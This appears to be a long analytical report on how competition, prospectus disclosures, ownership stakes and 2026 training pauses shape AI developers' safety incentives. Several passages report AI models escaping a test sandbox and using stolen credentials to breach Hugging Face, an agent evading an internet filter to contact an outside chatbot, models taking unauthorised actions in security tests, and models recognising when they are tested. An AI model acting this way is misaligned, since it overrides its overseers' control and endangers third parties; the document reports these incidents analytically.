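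The threat of regulation encourages developers to take care if they believe their own conduct will affect whether strict rules are introduced. Some companies ask for rules instead, as Microsoft did when it called for regulation of facial recognition that would require every company to invest in safeguards. Askell and colleagues explain that a company may lose money on safeguards against misuse when neither the courts nor the law makes it pay for the misuse.

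Staff can see safety work that customers can't. If good researchers are scarce and willing to leave, a developer may therefore have to behave well even in ways no buyer could check. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* recounts that Amodei and six other employees left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted a different approach to making AI safer. Their departure also shows the limits of this pressure, because it created another competitor and left OpenAI with fewer of the people most likely to object to its decisions.

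### Frequent errors and rare disasters

All of these pressures work better against frequent, visible errors than against rare disasters. If a developer worth $1 trillion has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a disaster that does $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $10 billion a year. But the developer can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $1 billion a year, even if a court would make it pay everything it had. A test that halved the risk would be worth $5 billion a year to the world but at most $500 million a year to the developer, so a purely profit-seeking developer would refuse to spend more than that on it.

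Now imagine that the developer's model makes small mistakes that also do $10 billion of damage a year, spread over thousands of business customers. The customers notice the mistakes, ask for refunds and move to other models. The developer may bear most of the $10 billion, so it has a strong reason to fix the model.

Customers also learn very little about the risk of a rare disaster before one happens. A developer that skips the test in the first example still has a 99% chance of avoiding a disaster over the next ten years. Until a disaster occurs, that developer looks just as safe as a more careful rival, and it releases its models sooner.

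The market pays for some protection against disasters by accident, because the same safety work can prevent both kinds of harm. Anthropic says it may discover dangerous abilities only after releasing a model and then have to withdraw or retrain it at significant expense, which gives it a commercial reason to test thoroughly before release. But the overlap is incomplete. Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that Anthropic also concedes its models may recognise when it is testing them, which limits what the tests can show. A model that behaves well in tests and everyday work, but badly in some rare situation, will satisfy customers until that situation arises.

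### What Anthropic told its investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document in which a company describes its business and risks before selling shares to the public. Investors can sue if a prospectus misleads them, so a company has reason to write it more carefully than an executive's speech. The threat of a lawsuit discourages companies from hiding risks, but not from listing too many. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies stock market listings, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common.

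Anthropic's list still took up 93 of the 335 pages in its prospectus, while SpaceX's took up 38 of 277, although SpaceX had rockets and satellites to cover as well as xAI. The difference fits Anthropic's habit of talking about danger, but it is poor evidence that either company is more careful than the other, because extra warnings take little effort to write and can protect a company in court.

Anthropic's warnings about other developers are more informative. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that the company told investors a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring "sweeping regulatory responses", even if Anthropic's own models cause no harm. It also warned that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures, which would leave risks that Anthropic's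 own precautions can't remove.

The risks described in these two warnings give Anthropic a selfish reason to care about its rivals' safety, but they also reduce the commercial return on its own safety work. Suppose five developers are equally likely to cause an incident that would hurt all of them equally. A developer that halves its own risk lowers the total risk by only a tenth, and its rivals get the same protection without spending anything. This is the hazard externality from the racing models, which Anthropic describes here as a risk to its own business.

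Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make developers more likely to cooperate on safety:

- They trust one another.
- They all gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- A developer loses little if it cooperates and the others don't.
- A developer gains little by cheating.
- They all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

Anthropic's warning about an incident at any developer suggests that the last condition holds, but its account of its own business suggests that the third does not. In the version of the prospectus that Wang and Soni describe, the company told investors that new models drive its revenue and that frequent, overlapping releases are "inherent to remaining at the frontier". A developer in that position could lose a lot if it slowed down and its rivals did not.

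Anthropic also wrote that it believes "the market will reward" reliable, trustworthy and secure AI. That is an opinion, and investors would find it hard to prove false in court. Elsewhere in the same document, Anthropic said its safety work was resource-intensive and had unclear returns. It did not disclose what it spends on safety research, but it had said earlier in September that this work used about 6% of its AI research computing power in a sample week in July. One week is a small sample, and the figure would be lower as a share of all Anthropic's computing power, most of which may serve customers.

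Anthropic's new shareholders could make restraint harder. If OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot, analysts might decide that Anthropic was slow and too safe, according to Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*. Anthropic has some legal protection against this pressure because it is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose. This allows it to accept lower profits for the sake of safety, but shareholders can still sell their shares.

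Anthropic told investors that its views on safety could also bring political backlash. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the risks the company named, including investigations, selective enforcement of rules, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas. Anthropic said it expected to keep speaking out anyway. The threat of regulation is supposed to discourage carelessness, but Anthropic feared that the government would punish it for asking for more care.

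### The dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology.

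In March, the government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, which allowed it to bar government contractors from using Anthropic's products. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) describes the two court cases that followed. In August, a federal court in California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The appeals court reasoned that Anthropic could influence the model's behavior because it had trained the model and could in theory send out updates. The court also cited times when the model had supposedly refused government requests.

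On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive. On 18 November, the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

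Anthropic estimates that the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business, Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports, but it is challenging the ban in court and so has a reason to make its losses look large. It also told investors that other customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. But the dispute did not stop its growth. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, and slightly more than that in the third quarter alone. Its November share sale raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous initial public offering.

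A military commander may consider a model unreliable if it refuses an order, so the limits Anthropic presented as a safeguard looked like a defect to its military customer. The people mass surveillance would harm were not buying the model. In that situation, a developer that cared only about profit would have dropped the limits.

Market pressure explains only part of the cost, though. An ordinary customer who disliked Anthropic's terms would have bought from someone else. The Pentagon could also restrict what its contractors bought, which made refusing it much more expensive. Other developers that sell to the government now know that it may do the same to them.

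### The race to the top

Anthropic argues that it can make the whole industry safer by competing at the frontier. It calls this a *race to the top*, in which a careful developer does well and its rivals copy its safety practices to avoid losing customers and staff. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the company describing its strategy as "a calculated bet". Anthropic reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* sets out a technical argument as well: a company can't lead on safety through theory alone, so it has to build advanced models.

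The best evidence for the argument is the spread of safety frameworks. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published its own framework in December, and Google DeepMind followed the next May. CBS News reported in 2025 that most major AI companies had teams like the one at Anthropic that tests each new model for dangerous abilities. The order of events is consistent with other companies copying Anthropic but doesn't prove that they did. The British government, for example, asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so some of them might have written frameworks anyway.

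The early frameworks were also modest, so a rival that copied one did not promise very much. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) describes such commitments as often relatively vague and thinly justified, but defends them as first versions that companies could test and improve.

A practice can also spread when lawmakers adopt it. California's law on safety frameworks, SB 53, binds companies that would never have copied Anthropic voluntarily. Anthropic endorsed SB 53. In 2024 it had opposed a stricter California bill, SB 1047, but it became more favourable after the bill was amended. Lansing takes this as a sign that the company supports the rules it prefers. Even so, the law it endorsed binds Anthropic as well as its rivals.

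The main objection is that Anthropic also speeds up the race. It gives OpenAI and Google another strong competitor, and in the models of AI races, developers put less effort into safety when the contest is close. Anthropic released a new Opus model ten days after Amodei published his essay on pacing AI development. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the company's core plan is to have its models improve their successors, and that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. He also reads it as saying that the company won't slow down unless the whole industry does.

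Anthropic's defence is that the race would go on without it. This is more plausible now, with four other American frontier developers and several Chinese ones, than it was in 2021. But OpenAI's founders in 2015 and Musk, when he launched xAI in 2023, used similar reasoning. They also said that they did not trust the existing leaders to develop AI safely, and each time they added another company to the race.

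The record supports a narrower claim than Anthropic makes. Rivals have adopted visible and fairly cheap practices, such as testing teams and written policies, which they could do without delaying their models. It is much harder to get rivals to copy a delay, because a developer that releases later falls behind its competitors.

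## What developers did when rivals pressed them

To study how rivalry affects risk-taking, researchers can pay people to play companies in a simplified race, change the rules and count how often the players take risks. They cannot have OpenAI develop the same model with and without rivals. Evidence about real companies is more relevant but much harder to interpret, because in the second half of 2026 the developers were dealing with accidents, an election and stock market listings as well as rivals.

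### People racing in pairs

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 338 people recruited online each played a company racing against one rival. In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. Safe development moved a player forward one step, and unsafe development moved them one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more immediately. Against a safe rival, it earned 2.4 units, while safe development earned 1. Against an unsafe rival, it earned 2 units, while safe development earned 0.6. The game ran for at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

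At the end, a winner could suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned. Each pair of players knew its maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90%. The chance of a setback was that maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development. With a maximum of 60%, a winner that had been unsafe half the time faced a 30% chance of losing everything. The loser kept its round earnings and faced no such risk.

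With these payoffs, a player's best choice can depend on what its rival does. In a game of nine rounds, the average length, two players who are always safe can expect 59 units each. If one is always unsafe instead, it wins the race and can expect about 109 units when the maximum risk is 10%, 49 at 60% and 12 at 90%, so at the two higher levels it would do better to stay safe. But against a rival that is always unsafe, a player that is always safe gets only 5.4 units, while one that is always unsafe can expect 61, 27 or 7 at the same three risk levels.

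Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they found no significant difference. Players' appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict unsafe choices either.

The rival's last move did predict a player's next choice. When the players were level and a player had just chosen safe development, the odds that the player would choose unsafe development next were 80% to 90% higher if the rival had chosen it in that round. For a player who otherwise had an even chance of choosing unsafe development, the probability would rise to about 65%.

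The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just acted safely, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of turning unsafe by about a quarter. That estimate was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When a player had just acted unsafely against a safe rival, the estimated effect of a lead was slightly in the opposite direction.

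The researchers looked for these patterns after their planned tests had failed, so a new experiment needs to confirm them. This experiment also cannot show that people take more risks in a race than they would alone, because every player had a rival and every pair competed for the same prize.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models and extended it to races with up to five players. They first tested the models' understanding with 41 questions about the rules, the state of the race and the payoffs. A model could recall the rules well and still lose track of the race or miscalculate what a choice was worth. Giving a model the correct arithmetic, or changing the labels for the two answers, could change its later choices even though the game was the same.

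The models had no common strategy. Two models that chose unsafe development about equally often could respond differently to the risk, to a rival's move or to being behind. In races with three to five players, unsafe choices did not rise or fall steadily as the number of players grew. The effect of a model's rank in the race depended on the model and on the personality the researchers assigned to the executive it played. A simulation of AI companies that used a single language model could therefore produce almost any result, depending on the model and the prompt.

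Neither study can show how companies behave. In both games, a setback hurts only the player that took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would also hurt rivals and the public, so companies have less reason to be careful than the players did. But companies also answer to regulators, have staff who may resign, and spend months on decisions that a player makes in seconds.

Players also always saw their rival's last move. A developer sees a rival's new model on the day of its release but may not hear about a pause in training until weeks later, if at all. If developers react to each other's visible moves as the players did, they will react to haste more often than to restraint.

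### Hurried testing before 2026

The best-known reports of developers shortening their safety tests under competitive pressure concern OpenAI. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that the company had squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into one week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI launched the model the day before Google's annual developer conference. The company replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

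In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days for evaluations that had once taken months. People familiar with the work blamed competition. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers had discovered some of its dangerous abilities only two months into the tests. OpenAI responded that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

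Both reports relied largely on unnamed sources. OpenAI also made a fair point in its second reply, since an automated test can do in an hour what once took a person a week. But automation helps most with dangers that testers already know to look for. The GPT-4 tester's example concerns abilities that people found only by working with the model for a long time, which testers are more likely to miss on a shorter schedule.

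### The pauses of summer 2026

In July 2026, several OpenAI models broke out of the isolated environment where the company was testing them. They reached the internet and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Inc. Russia reported that OpenAI stopped training one of the models involved. Altman had criticised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but he now said that development might have to slow down. He said the difficulty was finding a way to do so without shutting out competitors or appearing to collude with them.

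OpenAI announced a larger slowdown on 18 August. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI used the pause to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Heath (2026) added in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had moved resources to safety.

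Anthropic had announced nothing similar. Heath (2026) suggested in his newsletter that Anthropic might be further ahead in making its models behave as intended, that its unreleased models might be less capable than OpenAI's, or that it might have seen warning signs it had not discussed. Around the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused some training, for several weeks. Nolan (2026) traces the pause to two incidents that came to light in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

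So Heath's last explanation was at least partly right, and a developer that has announced no pause may still have paused. Nolan counts Anthropic as the second of the leading developers to disclose a pause, but that order does not show that Anthropic was copying OpenAI, because each company had its own incident to respond to.

Anthropic's pause also affected product development. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that its product teams stopped developing new features. Anthropic said it had paused some training environments to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the barriers around its models.

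### September's statements and what followed them

Staff also pressed the companies. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of the major AI developers signed a petition for a mechanism to slow development. Ghaffary and Metz report in *OpenAI open to slowing cutting-edge AI, CEO Sam Altman tells staff* that Altman told a company meeting in September that OpenAI might slow its work, perhaps together with other developers, but that some of them might refuse. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's top scientist, hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had a shared set of safety standards.

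Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on 12 September, but none of the four promised a specific delay that day.

Later that month, OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models while it worked on safety and security. The Press Trust of India reported that it did so because an agent had got past an internet filter during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. At the end of September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

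The other three American developers are harder to assess. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. But he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. By the time of Nolan's count, neither Google nor SpaceX had disclosed a training pause. SpaceX was not known to have changed its plans after Musk wrote that Amodei was right.

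### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text and other data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted better alignment and stronger protection for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. He adds that neither an incident nor a credible suspicion of one prompted the decision.

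That would make it different from the summer's pauses, but outsiders can do little to check it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one group of models and was moving on to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

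Before the announcement, Anthropic had said in its prospectus of 26 October that it had recently decided to delay pretraining a new model by more than a month, to protect the model's weights from theft. Tech Trenches accepts that the delay was real because the claim appeared in a prospectus. The blog objects that Anthropic first described the delay to investors as a risk and then, once its shares were trading, presented it to the public as leadership on safety. The two descriptions are compatible, since a delay can be both good for safety and bad for shareholders.

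Anthropic also adopted a rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt, and Anthropic decides which projects count as safety research.

Anthropic kept releasing models throughout this period. Opus 5.5 came out in September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, ten days before the company's shares began trading. The delay affected a model that customers had not yet seen. Anthropic was also withholding some newer models from general release until it had better filters against misuse.

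### How the rivals responded

Google released Gemini 4 Neon in the same weeks. The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* describes it as the fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks. It replaced Argon, which Google had introduced only on 1 October. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* reports a score of 61 on the Artificial Analysis index, third overall. In September, Hassabis had called Amodei's direction correct, but these releases do not look like a slowdown.

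They may make Google look faster than it was. Neon is a mid-tier model, and Artificial Analysis called its improvement over the larger Gemini 4 Carbon small. Google said that Neon kept Carbon's protections against severe misuse and passed 99.2% of an internal honesty test. The company planned to offer a cybersecurity version only to trusted defenders. A company can release several variants of a model it has already tested without advancing the frontier much. It could also release few models while training a far more capable one in private, which would be harder to detect and probably more dangerous.

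On 30 November, OpenAI published its own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become compared with people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company said in the statement that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards. It also decided to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, although the figures are commercially sensitive. Publishing them informs rivals about OpenAI's speed but does not commit it to slowing down.

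OpenAI wants shared standards so that cautious companies do not suffer a "competitive disadvantage", a phrase quoted in Mint's *People must remain in control of future*. Anthropic had similarly called in September for a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to slow down together. Both companies were willing to pause for some weeks on their own, but neither offered to keep going slowly if its rivals did not.

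Amodei thinks rivals do copy Anthropic, though through a slower process. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become more interested in that practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead rivals about what recruits value. Amodei gives no example of a rival that delayed a model because of this process.

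### What the delays cost

Anthropic had held back a model before any of these pauses. In October, Amodei wrote that the company had kept Mythos from release between February and June and had lost some of its lead by doing so. During that period, in February, it also dropped its general pledge to pause development if safeguards were not ready, PC Gamer reported.

| Delay in 2026 | Length | Earlier incident | Cost, according to the developer |
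|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos | February to June | None cited | Probably "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Hugging Face break-in | No figure |
| Anthropic pauses some training | Several weeks | Two incidents, including the UK test | No figure, but product work also stopped |
| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | Not stated | Agent reached an outside chatbot | "Real competitive cost" |
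| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | October release dropped | Poor results in internal tests | No figure |
| Anthropic postpones pretraining | At least six weeks | None, according to Amodei | Delay "very substantial" |

These descriptions don't quantify the loss. If the top score on Epoch AI's index kept rising as fast as it did in the autumn, a developer whose next release was six weeks late could fall about four points behind.

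The real loss could be much smaller. A late start to pretraining does not have to delay a release by the same amount, because a company can keep improving its existing models in the meantime. It can also use the computing power for other research or sell it. OpenAI had also lost time that autumn. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post estimated that safety problems had set OpenAI back by about as long as Anthropic's delay. If so, Anthropic may have lost little ground to its closest rival.

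Neither company had visibly fallen behind by late November. OpenAI had paused twice and still had a public model that matched Anthropic's best. But companies do much of the work on a model months before releasing it, so the effect of the autumn pauses may not appear until 2027.

Investors did not obviously punish Anthropic either. Heath had suggested in August that OpenAI's slowdown would have caused a strong market reaction if its shares had been trading. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning its delay made headlines. That doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, because MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy it, and careful readers of the prospectus already knew about the postponement.

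In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, judges the delay by how much it could improve safety. Lifland calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Six weeks is tiny by that standard, but it could still be enough time to fix a known weakness in the security around a model's weights.

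### Computing power and staff moved to safety

Both companies have published figures on the resources they give to safety. All of them are self-reported, and they measure different things.

OpenAI says that its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used for the inference (running trained models) that it monitors. Heath stresses that the 20% applies only to monitored inference, not to all the company's internal inference. If OpenAI monitored half of its internal inference, for example, the extra computing power would be 10% of the total for internal inference, and a smaller share of all the computing power the company uses.

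OpenAI's 20% is not comparable to the roughly 6% of AI research computing power that Anthropic reported for safety research. Monitoring a running model is different from safety research, and the two companies divided by different totals.

After moving about 150 product engineers in the summer, Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from teams that train and run its models. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, were moving in late November. Anthropic has not said what share of its staff these people make up, how long they will stay or whether the groups overlap.

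The November transfers are better evidence of a sacrifice than a larger safety budget would be, because they took engineers with scarce skills off training teams. A company with plenty of money can hire safety researchers without slowing model development. Some of the work also serves Anthropic commercially. The company says that it fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. These measures make it harder for criminals to steal a dangerous model and for competitors to obtain Anthropic's methods.

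### Why OpenAI and Anthropic paused

The year is a poor natural experiment because more than one thing changed. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that disclosed training pauses, had both had serious incidents with their own models and had both filed confidentially for a stock market listing earlier in the year. Their models were also among the most capable in the world. Any of these could help explain why they paused when others apparently did not, and two companies are too few to separate the effects.

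Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, lists explanations a cynic might offer for the August slowdown. The companies might have wanted to keep out competitors, rein in spending before going public, or cover for a shortage of computing power. Siegler also allows that they may simply have been frightened by what their models were doing.

The break-ins explain the summer pauses better than the cynical accounts do. The companies paused within weeks of the break-ins and spent the time on the weaknesses they had exposed. If OpenAI had paused because it was short of computing power, it probably would not have decided to use more of it for monitoring. But a company that cared only about profit might have done the same, because another break-in could have brought lawsuits and new regulation.

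Political pressure was strong by September. Amodei's essay appeared less than two months before the midterm elections, when members of Congress were asking to stay in session to deal with AI and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. This motive could explain the statements of 12 September even if the companies changed nothing about how they developed their models. It less convincingly explains OpenAI's pause later that month, which followed a new incident and took real work away from its most capable models.

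Anthropic's postponement of pretraining is the best candidate for restraint that no accident forced on it. The company had made the decision by 26 October, before both the election and its listing, so it could have had either in mind. A purely commercial company would also want better protection for model weights. The stated aim of improving alignment before training a stronger model is harder to explain by profit alone, although customers pay for well-behaved models too. Mowshowitz thinks that, across its wider record, Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite a real short-term disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice.

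The companies stopped some of their work for several weeks and remained among the leading developers, which weakens any claim that competition makes even a short delay impossible. There is much less evidence that one company's restraint leads to another's. As of early December, no developer was known to have paused because a rival had done so first.

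## How ownership and supply contracts between AI firms change incentives

AI developers are linked by ownership and supply contracts. Google owns part of Anthropic and rents computing power to it. Microsoft has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. SpaceX, which owns Grok, receives more than a billion dollars a month from Anthropic. Such links change what a company gains when a rival gets into trouble, and so what it gains by attacking the rival's safety record or racing against it. The models of AI races leave these links out and treat developers as separate companies, so any prize one wins comes at the others' expense.

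### Stakes, control and supply

A *controlling stake* in another firm carries enough votes to decide what the firm does. A *passive stake* gives a share of the firm's profits but no power over its decisions. A supply contract gives the supplier neither votes nor a share of the profits. The customer pays for what it receives, whether or not the customer makes money.

The standard treatment of passive stakes comes from two economists, Salop and O'Brien (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*. A firm that owns a share s of a rival, where s lies between 0 and 1, tries to maximise

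own profit + s × the rival's profit.

The firm still makes its own decisions, but it now bears part of any loss that those decisions cause the rival.

Suppose a developer can publicly attack a rival's safety record, which would bring it customers worth 60 and cost the rival 100. A developer with no stake in the rival gains 60. With a 30% stake, it loses 30 through its shares and gains 30 overall. With a 60% stake, the gain and loss cancel, so the attack is no longer profitable. In general, an attack stops being profitable once the attacker's stake s reaches its gain from new customers divided by the rival's loss.

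That ratio depends on where the rival's customers go. If nearly all of them move to the attacker, only a very large stake in the rival will deter the attack. If most go to other companies, the attacker might gain just 10 from an attack that costs the rival 100, and a 10% stake would be enough. The second case is common, since there are five American frontier developers and several Chinese ones. The calculation is the same whether the attack is true or false, so a stake that discourages slander also discourages fair warnings.

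Salop and O'Brien show that controlling a rival while owning only part of it can harm competition more than a full merger. Suppose a company controls a rival but owns only 30% of its profits. Ordering the rival to withdraw a product would cost the rival 100 and earn the controlling company 60 elsewhere. The controlling company would lose 30 through its shares and gain 60, so it would give the order. If it owned the whole rival, it would lose 100 to gain 60, so it would leave the product on sale.

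A parent company may have no AI model of its own but own part of a developer that competes with the one being criticised. If the criticism gains that competitor 60, a parent with a 2% stake gains 1.2, while a parent that owns the whole company gains all 60. A parent's executives therefore have much more reason to criticise other developers after buying one outright than after making a small investment.

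A supplier has less to lose than a shareholder from attacking a company. If the company responds by cancelling orders worth 50, and the supplier would have kept 40% of that as profit, the supplier loses 20. An attack that earned it 60 would still leave it 40 ahead. If it can sell the cancelled capacity to someone else at the same price, it loses nothing. A supplier also profits from its customer's spending, even when it is unwise. A supplier of computing power may therefore want a developer to train ever larger models when the developer's shareholders would prefer it to wait.

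### SpaceX, xAI and Tesla

Musk controlled both SpaceX and xAI before they merged, so SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a prospectus for its stock market listing, treats them as companies under common control. The deals of 2025 and 2026 therefore changed little about who could decide how carefully xAI tested Grok, though they did change whose money depended on it.

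In March 2025, xAI took over X, Musk's social network, in a deal that valued the two together at $113 billion. The Wall Street Journal reported in July that SpaceX had agreed to invest $2 billion in xAI. At the March valuation, that would have bought less than 2% of the company, so SpaceX's shareholders had gained only a small, passive interest in Grok, xAI's chatbot. For every $60 xAI earned from an attack on a rival, SpaceX would have earned about $1.

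In November 2025, shareholders of Tesla, the carmaker that Musk also runs, cast more votes for than against an advisory proposal to invest in xAI, although many abstained. Tesla announced in January 2026 that it would invest about $2 billion. Because Tesla is publicly traded and many index funds hold its shares, many people who had never chosen to invest in xAI now had a little money in it.

SpaceX then bought all of xAI, with effect from 2 February 2026. According to press reports at the time, the terms valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, and xAI's shareholders received 0.1433 of a SpaceX share for each xAI share. This gave them a fifth of the combined company. SpaceX's existing shareholders kept the rest, so their stake in Grok rose from a very small part to four-fifths. On the same valuations, Tesla's $2 billion was worth less than 0.2% of the combined company, so Tesla's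 shareholders had only a very small interest in Grok.

The merger also let Musk cover xAI's losses with profits from Starlink, the satellite internet service. Before the merger, xAI had to persuade outside investors to cover them. In 2025 the AI business, which includes X, lost $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion, according to Barchart's *The 180-Day Lease Holding Up SpaceX's $2 Trillion IPO*. Starlink made an operating profit of $4.4 billion. This funding makes it easier for xAI to accept a delay for safety, but also to keep racing when it is behind.

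In June, SpaceX went public, offering about 556 million shares at an expected $135 each, or $75 billion in total, which Hindustan Times called a record. The buyers received roughly 4% of the company's shares but less than 1% of its votes, because most of the votes belong to a second class of shares that carry ten votes each. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) put Musk's share of the votes at 85.1% before the listing, and SpaceX expected it to fall to 82.4% afterwards.

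Musk's ownership stake in SpaceX is much smaller than his share of the votes. Based on the share counts in the prospectus, he would hold about 46% of the company, including a large block that he keeps only if SpaceX meets certain targets. Other shareholders therefore bear more than half of the financial consequences of his decisions about Grok, and they cannot outvote him. He could release a model after too little testing over their objections, or hold one back for safety at their expense. Nasdaq's rules for controlled companies also exempt SpaceX from having a majority of independent directors on its board.

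Bloomberg reported in January, just before the xAI deal, that SpaceX was also considering a merger with Tesla. A merger would give Tesla's shareholders a substantial interest in Grok instead of their current tiny one. The two companies already work together. SpaceX told investors that they were jointly developing Macrohard, a system of AI agents meant to operate computers as people do, and had agreed on a general framework for Terafab, a chip-making project that Intel has joined. If those projects succeed, Tesla will profit from SpaceX's AI business as a partner, whatever happens to its shares.

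### The contract with Anthropic

On 6 May 2026, three months after the merger, Anthropic announced that it would rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. xAI had built it to train Grok. The agreement soon covered part of a second data centre, Colossus II. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what each company later told its investors.

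| | SpaceX's prospectus, June | Anthropic's prospectus, October |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| End of the term | May 2029 | Some time in 2029 |
| Total if neither side leaves early | About $44 billion to $46 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| Earliest date for giving notice | After three months | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
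| Length of notice, for either side | 90 days | 90 days |

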